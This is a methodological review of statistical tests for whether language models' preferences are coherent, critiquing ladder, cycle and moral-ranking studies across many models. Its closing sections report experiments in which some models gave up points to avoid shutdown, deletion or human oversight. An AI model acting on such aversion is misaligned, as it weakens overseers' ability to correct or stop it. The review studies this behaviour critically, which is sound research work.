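### Which aggregate to use

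| Purpose | Best summary | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether choices follow the tier order | Separate curves for each reference statement | Report how many are saturated |
| Show the general trend | Averaged curve | Draw the separate curves behind it |
| Find where a tier matches a reference statement | Even-split point | For a sudden jump, give the two tiers on either side |
| Compare tiers from different ladders | Joint Bradley–Terry fit | Check some predicted pairs directly |
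| Allow for statements that differ in noise | Thurstone fit with separate spreads | Compare each statement with many others |
| Price one good in units of another | Even-split quantity | State the amounts and give an interval |
| Call an outcome good or bad | Score relative to a separately estimated zero | Try more than one way of finding the zero |

For a first study of one ladder, the separate curves and their even-split points are usually enough. The joint models are worth using when there are too many pairs to ask about, or when researchers want to know about statements the language model has never compared. In either case, researchers should publish the counts for every tier, reference statement and presentation order, so that others can compute any of these summaries without having to recover the counts from a published one, which is impossible.

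## Testing whether the answers are consistent

A model with consistent preferences should pick a ladder's higher tiers at least as often as its lower ones, whichever reference statement they face. Ajayi and colleagues use several tests of this, and the tests can disagree about the same curve. They explain the main one with this example:

| Tier | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 | T7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
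| Win rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The curve climbs overall but drops by two percentage points between T4 and T5. In real data with twenty readable answers, the smallest possible drop is five points, because one answer changes the win rate by that much.

### Accuracy between tiers

The simplest test repeats the pair audit with the model under test, without the reference statements. Accuracy is the share of the 42 answers that favour the higher tier. If accuracy is low, a falling curve may only mean that the model ranks the tiers differently.

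A model can score highly without being able to tell neighbouring tiers apart, because only six of the 21 pairs are neighbours. If it guessed at random on those six and got every other pair right, it would still average 36 out of 42, or 86 per cent. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on neighbouring tiers separately. Even perfect accuracy does not show how the model compares the tiers with statements from outside the ladder.

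### Strict monotonicity

The strict test uses the reference statements. A preference curve passes if

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

where *p*₁ is the win rate of T1, and so on. The strict monotonicity rate is the share of a model's curves that pass. If 2,100 of 3,000 curves pass, the rate is 70 per cent. The example fails because 0.48 is less than 0.50.

This test detects every fall but doesn't measure its size, so a curve that drops by one answer counts the same as one that runs backwards from T1 to T7. It also doesn't measure how high the win rates are. A curve that rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.55 passes, as does one that rises from 0 to 1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that, in a similar test on investment choices, monotonicity restricts the order of the probabilities, so a model can sometimes pick the worse option without violating it.

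### What pass rate to expect

A pass rate of 60 per cent means little until we know what a random chooser and a consistent but noisy one would score. Ajayi and colleagues give neither baseline, so the figures below are separate calculations.

Seven different win rates can be arranged in 5,040 orders, only one of which rises throughout. Ties make passing somewhat easier, so a chooser that tosses a fair coin in each of twenty trials per tier passes about once in 560 curves.

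Another chooser might have true win rates of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, again with twenty independent trials per tier. At each of the six steps, the observed win rate has a 79 to 82 per cent chance of not falling. Multiplying the six chances gives a 27 per cent chance of no fall at any step, but this is too high, because neighbouring steps share a tier. If T4 happens to win more often than expected, a fall from T3 to T4 becomes less likely and a fall from T4 to T5 more likely. The exact figure is about 19 per cent. One can calculate it by working up from the lowest tier and, for each possible count at the next tier, adding the probabilities of all the counts at the current tier that don't exceed it.

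A chooser whose true win rates always rise therefore passes the strict test only about 20 per cent of the time. Adding trials raises this pass rate slowly, and even with eighty independent trials per tier it would be at most 63 per cent.

At temperature 0, repeated answers are near-copies, so a model gives only about two separate answers per tier, one in each order. This changes the baselines:

| Chooser | Twenty independent answers per tier | Two answers per tier, each copied ten times |
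|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.2% | 3% |
| Noisy, with true rates from 0.2 to 0.8 | 19% | 14% |
| Noisy, with the eye-operation ladder's win rates against the library as true rates | at most 56% | 44% |
| Always picks the statement it values more | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the model draws each answer at random once and then repeats it. This repetition helps the coin-tosser by creating ties, but it hurts the noisy choosers because their errors no longer average out.

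A model that scores 60 per cent is far more consistent than a random chooser, but its inconsistency could be anything from modest noise in all its choices to serious contradictions in a few. Researchers need a baseline fitted to the model's own win rates to tell these apart.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* applied a similar test to film preferences, counting how often three films formed a cycle, with each one beating the next and the last beating the first. Choosing by a fair coin flip produces cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Noisy choosers simulated from each language model's Bradley–Terry scores produced cycles in 16.1 to 19.9 per cent of triples, while the language models themselves produced them in only 3.8 to 12.7 per cent.

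Research on people shows what can go wrong without a model of noise. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* reports an experiment in which 30 people chose between gambles, seeing each pair twenty times. The researchers used a descriptive index to class 18 of the 30 as intransitive. In a commentary on the paper, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) compared statistical models of the same choices and found that models allowing intransitivity fitted best for only seven people. Transitive models fitted best for 14, and the evidence was too weak to classify the other nine. One of the 14 scored 0.42 on the index, well above the cut-off, while another person who scored just 0.30 strongly violated both transitive models. The strict monotonicity rate has the same weakness as the index, because it counts falls without estimating how many would occur from noise alone.

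Researchers can instead test the order of the underlying rates. *Multibridge* describes software for testing such hypotheses. If nothing is known about seven rates beforehand, the chance that they rise throughout is 1 in 5,040. If the data raise that chance to 5 per cent, they favour a rising order by a factor of 252 over a model that allows any order. A curve with a small dip can therefore be strong evidence for the expected order, even though it fails the strict test.

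### Measuring the overall trend

Ajayi and colleagues add two measures that tolerate small dips. The first is isotonic regression, which finds the never-falling curve closest to the data. Where neighbouring win rates are in the wrong order, it replaces them with their average. In the example, T4 and T5 both become 0.49 and the other five points don't change.

The fit is then scored by *R*², which is 1 when the fitted curve matches the data exactly. The squared errors add up to 0.0002 and the squared distances of the win rates from their mean add up to 0.4885, so

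*R*² = 1 − 0.0002 / 0.4885 ≈ 0.9996

Because *R*² compares the errors with the total variation in the curve, it can make a large fall look minor and a tiny one look serious:

| Win rates from T1 to T7 | Largest fall | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1, 1 | 50 points | 0.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.95, 1, 1, 1 | 5 points | 0.13 |

Ajayi and colleagues also fit the closest curve that never rises, and report whichever *R*² is higher. A curve that steadily falls when it should rise therefore scores 1. Their average *R*² of 0.93 shows that most curves have a clear direction, but not whether that direction is correct.

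The second measure, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, does depend on direction. It takes every pair of tiers and compares each answer about the lower tier with each answer about the higher one, counting how often the higher tier does better. With the same number of answers for every tier, the result depends on a simple weighted sum:

−3*p*₁ − 2*p*₂ − *p*₃ + *p*₅ + 2*p*₆ + 3*p*₇

The example gives 3.63. If the tier made no difference, this sum would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 for twenty independent answers per tier. The result is about six standard deviations above zero, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

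The formula leaves out *p*₄, so the trend would remain highly significant even if T4's win rate dropped to zero. A significant result means that higher tiers tend to win more often than lower ones, but the curve may not rise at every step.

### Separating real falls from chance

An appendix to *Incoherent Values?* describes three further measures, though the paper's tables of results leave them out.

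One test is to count significant reversals. Each win rate gets a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. A reversal is significant if the higher of two neighbouring tiers has the lower win rate and their intervals don't overlap. In the example, the intervals for T4 and T5 overlap almost completely, so the curve has no significant reversals.

Requiring 95 per cent intervals not to overlap is a stricter standard than it sounds. With twenty trials, a win rate of 0.50 has an interval from 0.30 to 0.70, and the next tier's win rate has to drop to 0.05 before the intervals separate. In *Contrasting Diversity Values*, MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013) ran simulations for ecologists who compare intervals this way. They found that this standard gave a false alarm less than 1 per cent of the time, and that 84 per cent intervals came closest to an ordinary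 5 per cent test. With 84 per cent intervals, a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 would count.

Another measure, the erratic flip rate, is based on which statement the model prefers at each tier. A tier counts as preferred if its whole interval is above one half (at least 15 picks out of 20), rejected if the whole interval is below one half (at most five picks), and undecided otherwise. A curve is erratic if it switches between preferred and rejected more than once. This measure comes closest to the argument from transitivity, which concerns preferences rather than small changes in win rates. The example switches once, between T2 and T6, so it isn't erratic.

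Both measures can miss a curve that declines gradually. Win rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 contain no significant reversal and only one switch, and their *R*² is 1. The strict test and the Jonckheere–Terpstra test both detect the decline.

The third measure is a bootstrap. It treats the observed win rates as the true ones, draws new counts from them 2,000 times and records the share of simulated curves that never fall. Ajayi and colleagues interpret a share of at least one half as a sign that the falls in the observed curve could be noise, and a lower share as a sign that they are real.

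That cut-off is unreliable because the observed curve already contains noise and the bootstrap adds more. Observed win rates that rise from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1 would score about 0.19, so the bootstrap would indicate genuine falls in a curve that has none. The position-biased model described earlier, with win rates of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, would score about 0.24.

A better test would be to simulate from the closest curve that never falls and count how often chance alone produces falls as large as those observed. Suppose T4 in the example wins ten of its twenty trials and T5 wins nine. The fitted rate for both is 0.475. At that rate, T5 would score below T4 about 44 per cent of the time, so the fall is no evidence of inconsistency.

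### Saturated curves and copied answers

Two features of the data can mislead these tests. Ajayi and colleagues address neither, and the examples below are not from their paper.

The first is saturation, because constant curves pass the strict test automatically. Suppose 1,200 of a model's 3,000 curves stay at 0 or 1, and 900 of the other 1,800 pass. The model's strict monotonicity rate is then 70 per cent, even though half of the informative curves fail.

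Comparing the strict test with the trend test can reveal this problem, since a constant curve has no trend. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, 80.1 per cent of curves passed the strict test but only 58.0 per cent had a significant upward trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. Researchers should publish the pass rate for unsaturated curves alongside the overall rate.

Copied answers cause the opposite problem by making weak evidence look strong. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, the confidence intervals and the bootstrap all treat the twenty trials as independent. Survey statisticians correct for related answers with the design effect, which *GYROval* gives as

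design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the average number of answers in a group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for exact copies. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that they are worth. With ten exact copies in each order, the design effect is 10, so twenty answers are worth two.

Even slight similarity between responses to the same prompt can make confidence intervals too narrow. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt were only slightly alike (ρ = 0.171), but the design effect was 5.15, so the sample was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. The published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

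For example, suppose a model comparing each tier of a ladder with a reference statement always picks the reference, except when T7 is listed first. The win rates are 0 for T1 to T6 and 0.5 for T7. Treating the 140 answers as independent puts the Jonckheere–Terpstra result 4.9 standard deviations above zero, which appears to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring without a real trend. But the model gave only 14 distinct answers, and just one of them favoured a tier over the reference. If that tier were chosen at random, it would be T7 one time in seven.

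Copying can also create false reversals. If the win rate falls from 0.5 to 0 at the next tier, the confidence intervals don't overlap and the reversal counts as significant, even though only one distinct answer has changed.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, recommends resampling whole groups of related answers instead of individual answers. In a ladder experiment, each ladder is a natural group because its 30 curves all use the same seven tiers. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard corrections, so 100 ladders are enough.

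The correction can be large. If a model passes on 60 per cent of 3,000 independent curves, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. If curves from the same ladder have a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8 and the standard error rises to 2.3 points.

### Predicting held-out choices

The last test checks whether knowing the tier helps predict answers that were not used to train a statistical model. Each ladder has 210 combinations of tier and reference statement. Ajayi and colleagues randomly assign 80 per cent of them to a training set and keep the other 42 for testing. All twenty answers to a combination go into the same set, so copies of a training answer can't turn up in the test set.

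They fit the logistic regression described earlier to the training set, then score its predictions on the test set by the area under the curve (AUC). If one test answer that favoured the tier and one that favoured the reference statement are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the regression gave the first a higher probability of favouring the tier, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than guesses, and 1 means they separate the two kinds of answer perfectly.

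A high AUC doesn't prove that the tier matters, because some reference statements are easier to beat than others. In the invented counts for the eye-operation ladder, the model picks the tier in 72 of 140 trials against the library and 32 of 140 against the children's hospital. Predicting these answers from the reference statement alone gives an AUC of 0.65. Using the tier as well raises the AUC to 0.90.

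Ajayi and colleagues therefore shuffle the tier labels among the 210 combinations 200 times, each time refitting the regression and scoring it on the same test combinations. Shuffling breaks the link between tier and choice, but the regression can still learn which reference statements usually win, so the AUC still averages about 0.66 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.92 with the real ones. The shuffled average ranges from 0.53 to 0.76 across model configurations, so comparing the raw AUCs of two models can be misleading.

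For each ladder, the test then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real AUC) / (1 + 200)

A low *p* means that shuffled labels rarely predict as well as the real ones. The lowest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

With 100 ladders and a threshold of 0.05, about five ladders would pass by chance even if the tiers carried no information. To limit these false discoveries, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the 100 *p*-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / 100. The ladder with that *p*-value and all those ranked before it pass. On average, at most about 5 per cent of the ladders that pass should be false discoveries.

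With 200 shuffles, the procedure cannot produce a *p*-value as low as 0.0045, the threshold for the ninth-lowest *p*-value, so no ladder can pass unless at least ten do. This made no difference in the experiment, where about 95 per cent of ladders passed, but it could hide a real effect confined to a few ladders. Running more shuffles would fix this without asking the language model any more questions.

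Each shuffle moves all twenty answers to a combination together, so copied answers don't inflate the significance of this test as they do with the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. Saturation can still prevent the test from working. Ajayi and colleagues had to leave out three ladder–model pairings because every answer in the test set was the same.

A ladder could also pass this test even if the model ranked T5 below T4 against every reference statement, because the fitted line never decreases. The split is random, so the training data normally include every tier and nearly every reference statement. A harder test would fit the regression to T1 through T6 and predict the choices at T7, which would be closer to the original question of whether a model's values extend to new cases.

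### Diagnosing the fault

The tests are most useful in combination, because different faults produce different patterns of results.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy on neighbouring tiers | The model disagrees with the ladder's order or can't tell the tiers apart | Rewrite the tiers |
| High accuracy, but many curves with small falls | Noise | Compare the pass rate with that of a simulated noisy chooser |
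| High accuracy and a clear upward trend, but large falls against some reference statements | The value of a tier depends on the statement beside it | Repeat those comparisons in new wordings |
| High strict monotonicity rate, but few significant trends | Saturated curves | Use reference statements closer in value to the tiers |
| High *R*², but a downward trend | A reversed ladder or a coding error | Check the tier labels and the direction of the scale |
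| Significant trends in single curves, but held-out predictions no better than with shuffled labels | Copied answers counted as independent | Count one answer per order |
| High AUC with both real and shuffled labels | The reference statements, not the tiers, explain the predictions | Report the gain over shuffled labels |

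## What the tests have found about language models

In early 2025, the evidence suggested that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models improve. Mazeika and colleagues had tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several generations of Llama and Qwen, on their 500 outcomes. They took random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often each model's preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choices.

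More capable models also chose more decisively, and a single utility function predicted more of their held-out choices. Their utilities for gambles came closer to the expected utility, which is the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, the expected utility of a gamble that pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise is halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0.

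Mazeika and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, but most of their charts plot the results against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The finding is therefore mainly about capability. Part of the fall in cycles may also come from more capable models being more decisive, because a model with almost no preference between many outcomes picks nearly at random and forms cycles by accident.

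The good fit has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities for seven models from 2025 and 2026 in four areas. Three areas involved numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, animal species or country, and the fourth was political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every area. The small Qwen3.5 9B reached 93.6 per cent. However, a simple preference for saving more lives would predict many of the choices in the first three areas, and the fit was weakest for policies.

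Even a good fit can have systematic errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity in every model and dataset it tested, more than a single noisy ranking could explain.

### The ladder results

Ajayi and colleagues used ten models to compare 100 ladders with 30 reference statements. They ran six of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 16 configurations. All figures in the table are percentages.

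| Model | Reasoning | Higher tier picked in direct comparisons | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2 | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8 | 76.0 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | on | 94.2 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | off | 97.7 | 71.9 | 89.6 |
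| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9 | 60.0 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Small | on | 98.9 | 59.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8 | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4 | 54.1 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8 | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | 10.1 | 87.4 |
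| Average | | 97.4 | 59.5 | 77.2 |

When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder, they picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time. When they compared the tiers with reference statements, only 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell as the tiers rose. Success at the first task was only weakly correlated with success at the second, at about 0.15 across the 15 configurations with both figures. GPT-5.4 with reasoning ordered the tiers best, but more than 40 per cent of its curves fell somewhere.

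Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the coherence of language models, but the same model can have both a low cycle rate and a high failure rate. Each pair of tiers forms a set of three with the reference statement, so a curve contains 21 such sets, and a cycle in any one of them makes the curve fall. If every curve that fell contained exactly one cycle, 40.5 per cent of curves would fail but only 1.9 per cent of the sets would be cyclic. The real share of cyclic sets could be higher or lower, because some curves contain several cycles and others fall without crossing one half.

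The ladder test is therefore a stricter test of much the same property. Most of its options are also close in value, which is rare in random sets drawn from 500 unrelated outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues did not report cycle rates for their models, so the two studies can't be compared on a common measure.

### Flat curves at the top of the table

Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest share of curves that never fall and the lowest share with a significant rise. Saturation would explain both results, since a flat curve never falls but doesn't rise either.

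The curves that pass the strict test without a significant rise must be flat or nearly flat, because a single jump of 0.5 at any tier would make the rise significant. Excluding the 22 per cent of Opus's curves that must belong to this group would lower its pass rate with reasoning from 80 to 74 per cent.

A fairer ranking would count only curves that never fall and also rise significantly. Ajayi and colleagues don't report that percentage, but their figures put bounds on it. For Opus with reasoning, it is at most 58.0 per cent, because no more than that share of its curves rise significantly. For Nemotron without reasoning, 71.9 per cent of curves never fall and only 10.4 per cent lack a significant rise, so at least 61.5 per cent meet both conditions. Nemotron would therefore rank above Opus, as would GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, if only just, with at least 58.6 per cent.

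The test with shuffled tier labels also suggests saturation. In this test, the regression predicts best when some reference statements nearly always win and others nearly always lose. Its AUC is highest for both versions of Opus, at about 0.76, and lowest for Nemotron without reasoning, at 0.53. Across all 16 configurations, those with a higher AUC tend to have a smaller share of significant rises (correlation −0.87).

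Saturation also affects how to interpret the held-out predictions. Ajayi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between a model's strict monotonicity rate and its AUC with the real labels. The correlation drops to about 0.25 when that AUC is replaced with its gain over the AUC with shuffled labels. This suggests that differences between reference statements account for much of the original correlation, although the comparison is imperfect because a model with a high shuffled AUC has less room to gain.

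Opus's score is weaker evidence of coherence than it appears in the table, but this doesn't mean that Opus is less coherent than Nemotron. The values Opus assigns to the tiers may simply be far from those of most reference statements. Using references closer in value to the tiers could raise or lower its score.

### The base model

GLM-4.5 Base, the version of GLM-4.5 not trained to follow instructions, is at the bottom of the table. Ajayi and colleagues used a one-sided trend test that detects only rises, and 87.4 per cent of the base model's curves passed it, so at most 12.6 per cent could have a downward trend. This contradicts their description of the curves as having a strong but "wrongly-directed" trend.

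A more likely explanation is that most of the curves rise with small dips. Such dips are almost inevitable if the scores are exact probabilities, because these hardly ever tie.

The base model's 10.1 per cent is therefore a poor baseline for the other models. Ajayi and colleagues' use of the base model as an example of a model whose choices depend on the tiers but lack a consistent order is also poorly supported. Without the base model, the average share of curves that never fall is 62.8 per cent.

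### Does size help?

Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. Without reasoning, the share of curves that never fall was 25.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1 per cent for Mini and 41.3 per cent for the full GPT-5.4. Mini also had the highest share of the three with reasoning on. Two tiny models without reasoning, Ministral 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, roughly matched GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

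Saturation can't explain why GPT-5.4 Mini scores higher than GPT-5.4. Fewer of GPT-5.4's curves rise significantly, so it probably has more flat curves than Mini, and flat curves would raise its score.

When tiers are compared directly with each other, larger models in this family order them better, much as Mazeika and colleagues would predict. Without reasoning, Nano ordered every pair correctly on 24 ladders, Mini on 56 and GPT-5.4 on 70. With reasoning, the counts were 64, 79 and 85. But the improvement doesn't carry over to comparisons with outside statements.

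Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model's values more coherent. This is only a guess, because a comparison of three models from one company can't separate the effect of distillation from other differences in training. Nano, the smallest, was also the least coherent when the models answered without reasoning. A better test would compare distilled and undistilled versions of a model at many sizes, all otherwise trained the same way.

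The study gives good reason to doubt that coherence rises automatically with size. It is weaker evidence on whether coherence rises with capability because Ajayi and colleagues, unlike Mazeika and colleagues, did not compare their results with capability scores.

### Does reasoning help?

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall for five of them, by a large amount for the three GPT-5.4 models and a small amount for Opus and Nemotron. For the sixth, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the share dropped from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

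The share of curves with a significant rise fell for all six models, so reasoning may have flattened some curves instead of putting them in order. The last two columns of the next table give the lowest and highest possible percentages of curves that rise significantly without ever falling.

| Model | Change in curves that never fall (points) | Change in curves with a significant rise (points) | Both, reasoning off | Both, reasoning on |
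|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +32.9 | −9.3 | 11.4–25.3 | 35.0–58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +20.2 | −12.3 | 36.4–54.1 | 44.3–70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +17.3 | −10.9 | 18.5–41.3 | 24.9–58.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | +4.1 | −5.5 | 39.5–63.5 | 38.1–58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | +2.1 | −15.3 | 61.5–71.9 | 48.3–74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | −8.8 | −3.3 | 58.6–79.1 | 46.5–70.7 |

Only Nano's gain is certain by this standard, because its lowest possible figure with reasoning is higher than its highest possible figure without it. Mini and GPT-5.4 probably improved too, but based on the published figures, flat curves could account for their entire gain. For Opus and Nemotron, it is unclear whether the figure rose or fell. Anyone with the raw data could settle this quickly by counting the curves that meet both conditions.

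Comparing models, Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most where coherence is weakest, as with Nano. Comparing topics, they conclude that it helps most where a model is already fairly coherent, and they infer that reasoning brings out an existing order rather than creating a new one. These conclusions are in tension, and the evidence for the second is weak. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. Religion has a single ladder with 30 curves, so the rise there amounts to one extra curve.

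### Differences between topics

Without reasoning, the average share of curves that never fall ranged from 38 per cent on personal freedom to 68 per cent on life and species. With reasoning, it ranged from 39 to 89 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues think the differences between topics reflect the training data, because people disagree more about freedom and religion than about saving lives.

These averages come from three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species and one on religion. With a ρ of 0.2 and a pass rate of 60 per cent, as in the earlier design-effect example, the standard error is about 23 percentage points for a topic with one ladder, 13 for three and 12 for four. The 30-point gap between personal freedom and life and species is then only 1.7 standard errors. With reasoning, the gap is 50 points, or 2.8 standard errors, but these two topics are the most extreme of 12,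 and some large gaps between extremes would appear by chance.

Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because they are all tested on the same ladders. If one of the three ladders on personal freedom has a badly written tier, it can lower every model's score. At least one result also counts against the explanation based on disagreement. With reasoning, 86 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's curves on global politics never fell, even though people often disagree about that topic. Ten or more ladders on each topic would make these comparisons much more informative.

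### Ranking moral violations

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency without a ladder. Five models, including GPT-5.2, judged which of two moral violations was worse. The violations broke seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers grouped them into six levels of severity and compared violations only within a level. They showed every pair in both orders and analysed the orders separately, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The models answered without reasoning first, and the researchers read the probabilities of the answers directly.

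In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles matched the more likely answer for all 21 pairs. Random answers would fit some ranking in only about one set in 416. But the preferences were often weak. Only eight sets still fitted a ranking when the researchers required the favoured answer to have a probability of at least 0.9, and six of those were from GPT-5.2.

The rankings also depended heavily on which violation was presented first. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of intransitive choices in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm dropped from the worst violation to the second least bad.

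The researchers also checked whether each model might be drawing from several rankings, as a person might rank loyalty higher on some days than on others. This fitted only 13 sets. Several rankings can fit worse than one because the two tests have different requirements. Suppose a model picks X over Y 95 per cent of the time, and Y over Z equally often. Any mixture of rankings must then place X above Z at least 90 per cent of the time. If the model picks X over Z only 55 per cent of the time, its choices fit no mixture of rankings, but they still fit the single ranking X, Y, Z because the model favours the higher-ranked option in each pair.

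The models looked much more consistent when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Yet none of Gemini's 12 sets had fitted a mixture on its own, and the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their separate sets.

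This is a reason for caution about the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025, because they also averaged over the two presentation orders before looking for cycles. Their averaging is easier to justify, though, because it combined answers about the same two outcomes rather than about different violations. It would be useful to know how often their models' preferences formed cycles within each order.

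### Points against pain and pleasure

Other experiments vary the strength of a consequence for the model itself. In a game that Keeling and colleagues devised in 2024, a model is told to get as many points as possible. It chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In one version, choosing 3 also brings a momentary feeling of pain, and in the other, choosing 2 brings pleasure. The researchers varied the strength of the feeling, expressed in numbers or words, and asked each question 50 times.

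Four of the nine models had at least one threshold beyond which most answers gave up points:

| Model | Pain, in numbers | Pain, in words | Pleasure, in numbers | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4o | yes | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o mini | no | no | no | yes |

Some of the other models reacted to the presence of pain but not its strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, and they nearly always took the points when the alternative was pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models avoid pain and that training for helpfulness made them choose points over pleasure. If so, these models might still represent different strengths of pain without showing it in their choices.

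Refusals could also produce a statistically significant slope. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 39 of 50 runs when the prompt offered "intense" pleasure, and in all 50 when the pleasure was "extremely intense". The analysis counted every refusal as giving up points, which looked like a stronger preference for intense pleasure, even though some of the model's replies expressed discomfort with the offer. Refusals therefore need to be plotted as a separate curve.

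All nine models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Unlike a ladder, the design also includes an instruction to maximise points, so a model that gives some up is disobeying. A model that always takes the points may have no preference about pain, or it may just follow instructions closely.

### Threats to the model itself

Mikaelson and colleagues kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with consequences that an AI system could face: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight, deletion and free time. They tested eight models (they sometimes write seven), which made 48 pairs of model and consequence. They varied the intensity from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

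In 23 of the 48 pairs, the intensity had a statistically significant effect on how often the model took the most points, but only five pairs counted as coherent trade-offs. The paper gives the coherent share as 10.4 per cent in one place, which is all five pairs, and 8.3 per cent in another, which matches the four with a sharp threshold and leaves out the one with a gradual change.

The count of five depends on a strict rule that the share of answers taking the points must never change direction from one level to the next. A single answer out of 50 can break it. Mikaelson and colleagues classed 17 more pairs as "weak", but in 11 of these the share varied by more than 70 percentage points between levels. In four of these 11, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other. About a third of the 48 pairs therefore show a large response to intensity, though the share does not always move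 in a consistent direction.

The effect size measure causes a further problem, because it compares levels 0 to 5 with levels 6 to 10. If a model switches completely between levels 0 and 1, nearly all its answers are the same in both groups. Claude Opus 4.1 did this when the prompt threatened deletion, and scored 0.58, below the 0.8 needed for the top class.

Two of the five coherent pairs are also doubtful as evidence of a graded trade-off. The gradual one came from the prompt with the copying error, and in the other, Opus 4.1 reacted to any nonzero chance of deletion, whatever its size. Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer example, because it took the points until the stated risk of deletion reached 5 out of 10.

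Newer models didn't always show more significant effects than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed six and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed none, but GPT-5 showed only four, compared with six for the older GPT-4o. These differences could come from changes in safety training as easily as from changes in capability.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown or deletion only because it would stop them from earning points later. They told the models that this was the final round, so future points should no longer matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, which is hard to explain as a concern about future points.

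They report partial support for the idea in GPT-5, whose response to restricted capabilities was no longer significant in the final-round test. But the smaller sample is enough to explain the loss of significance. The final-round test used 10 answers per level instead of 50, and the slope only weakened from −0.20 to −0.16. With a fifth of the data, a slope of −0.16 should give a *p*-value of about 0.13, close to the reported 0.15.

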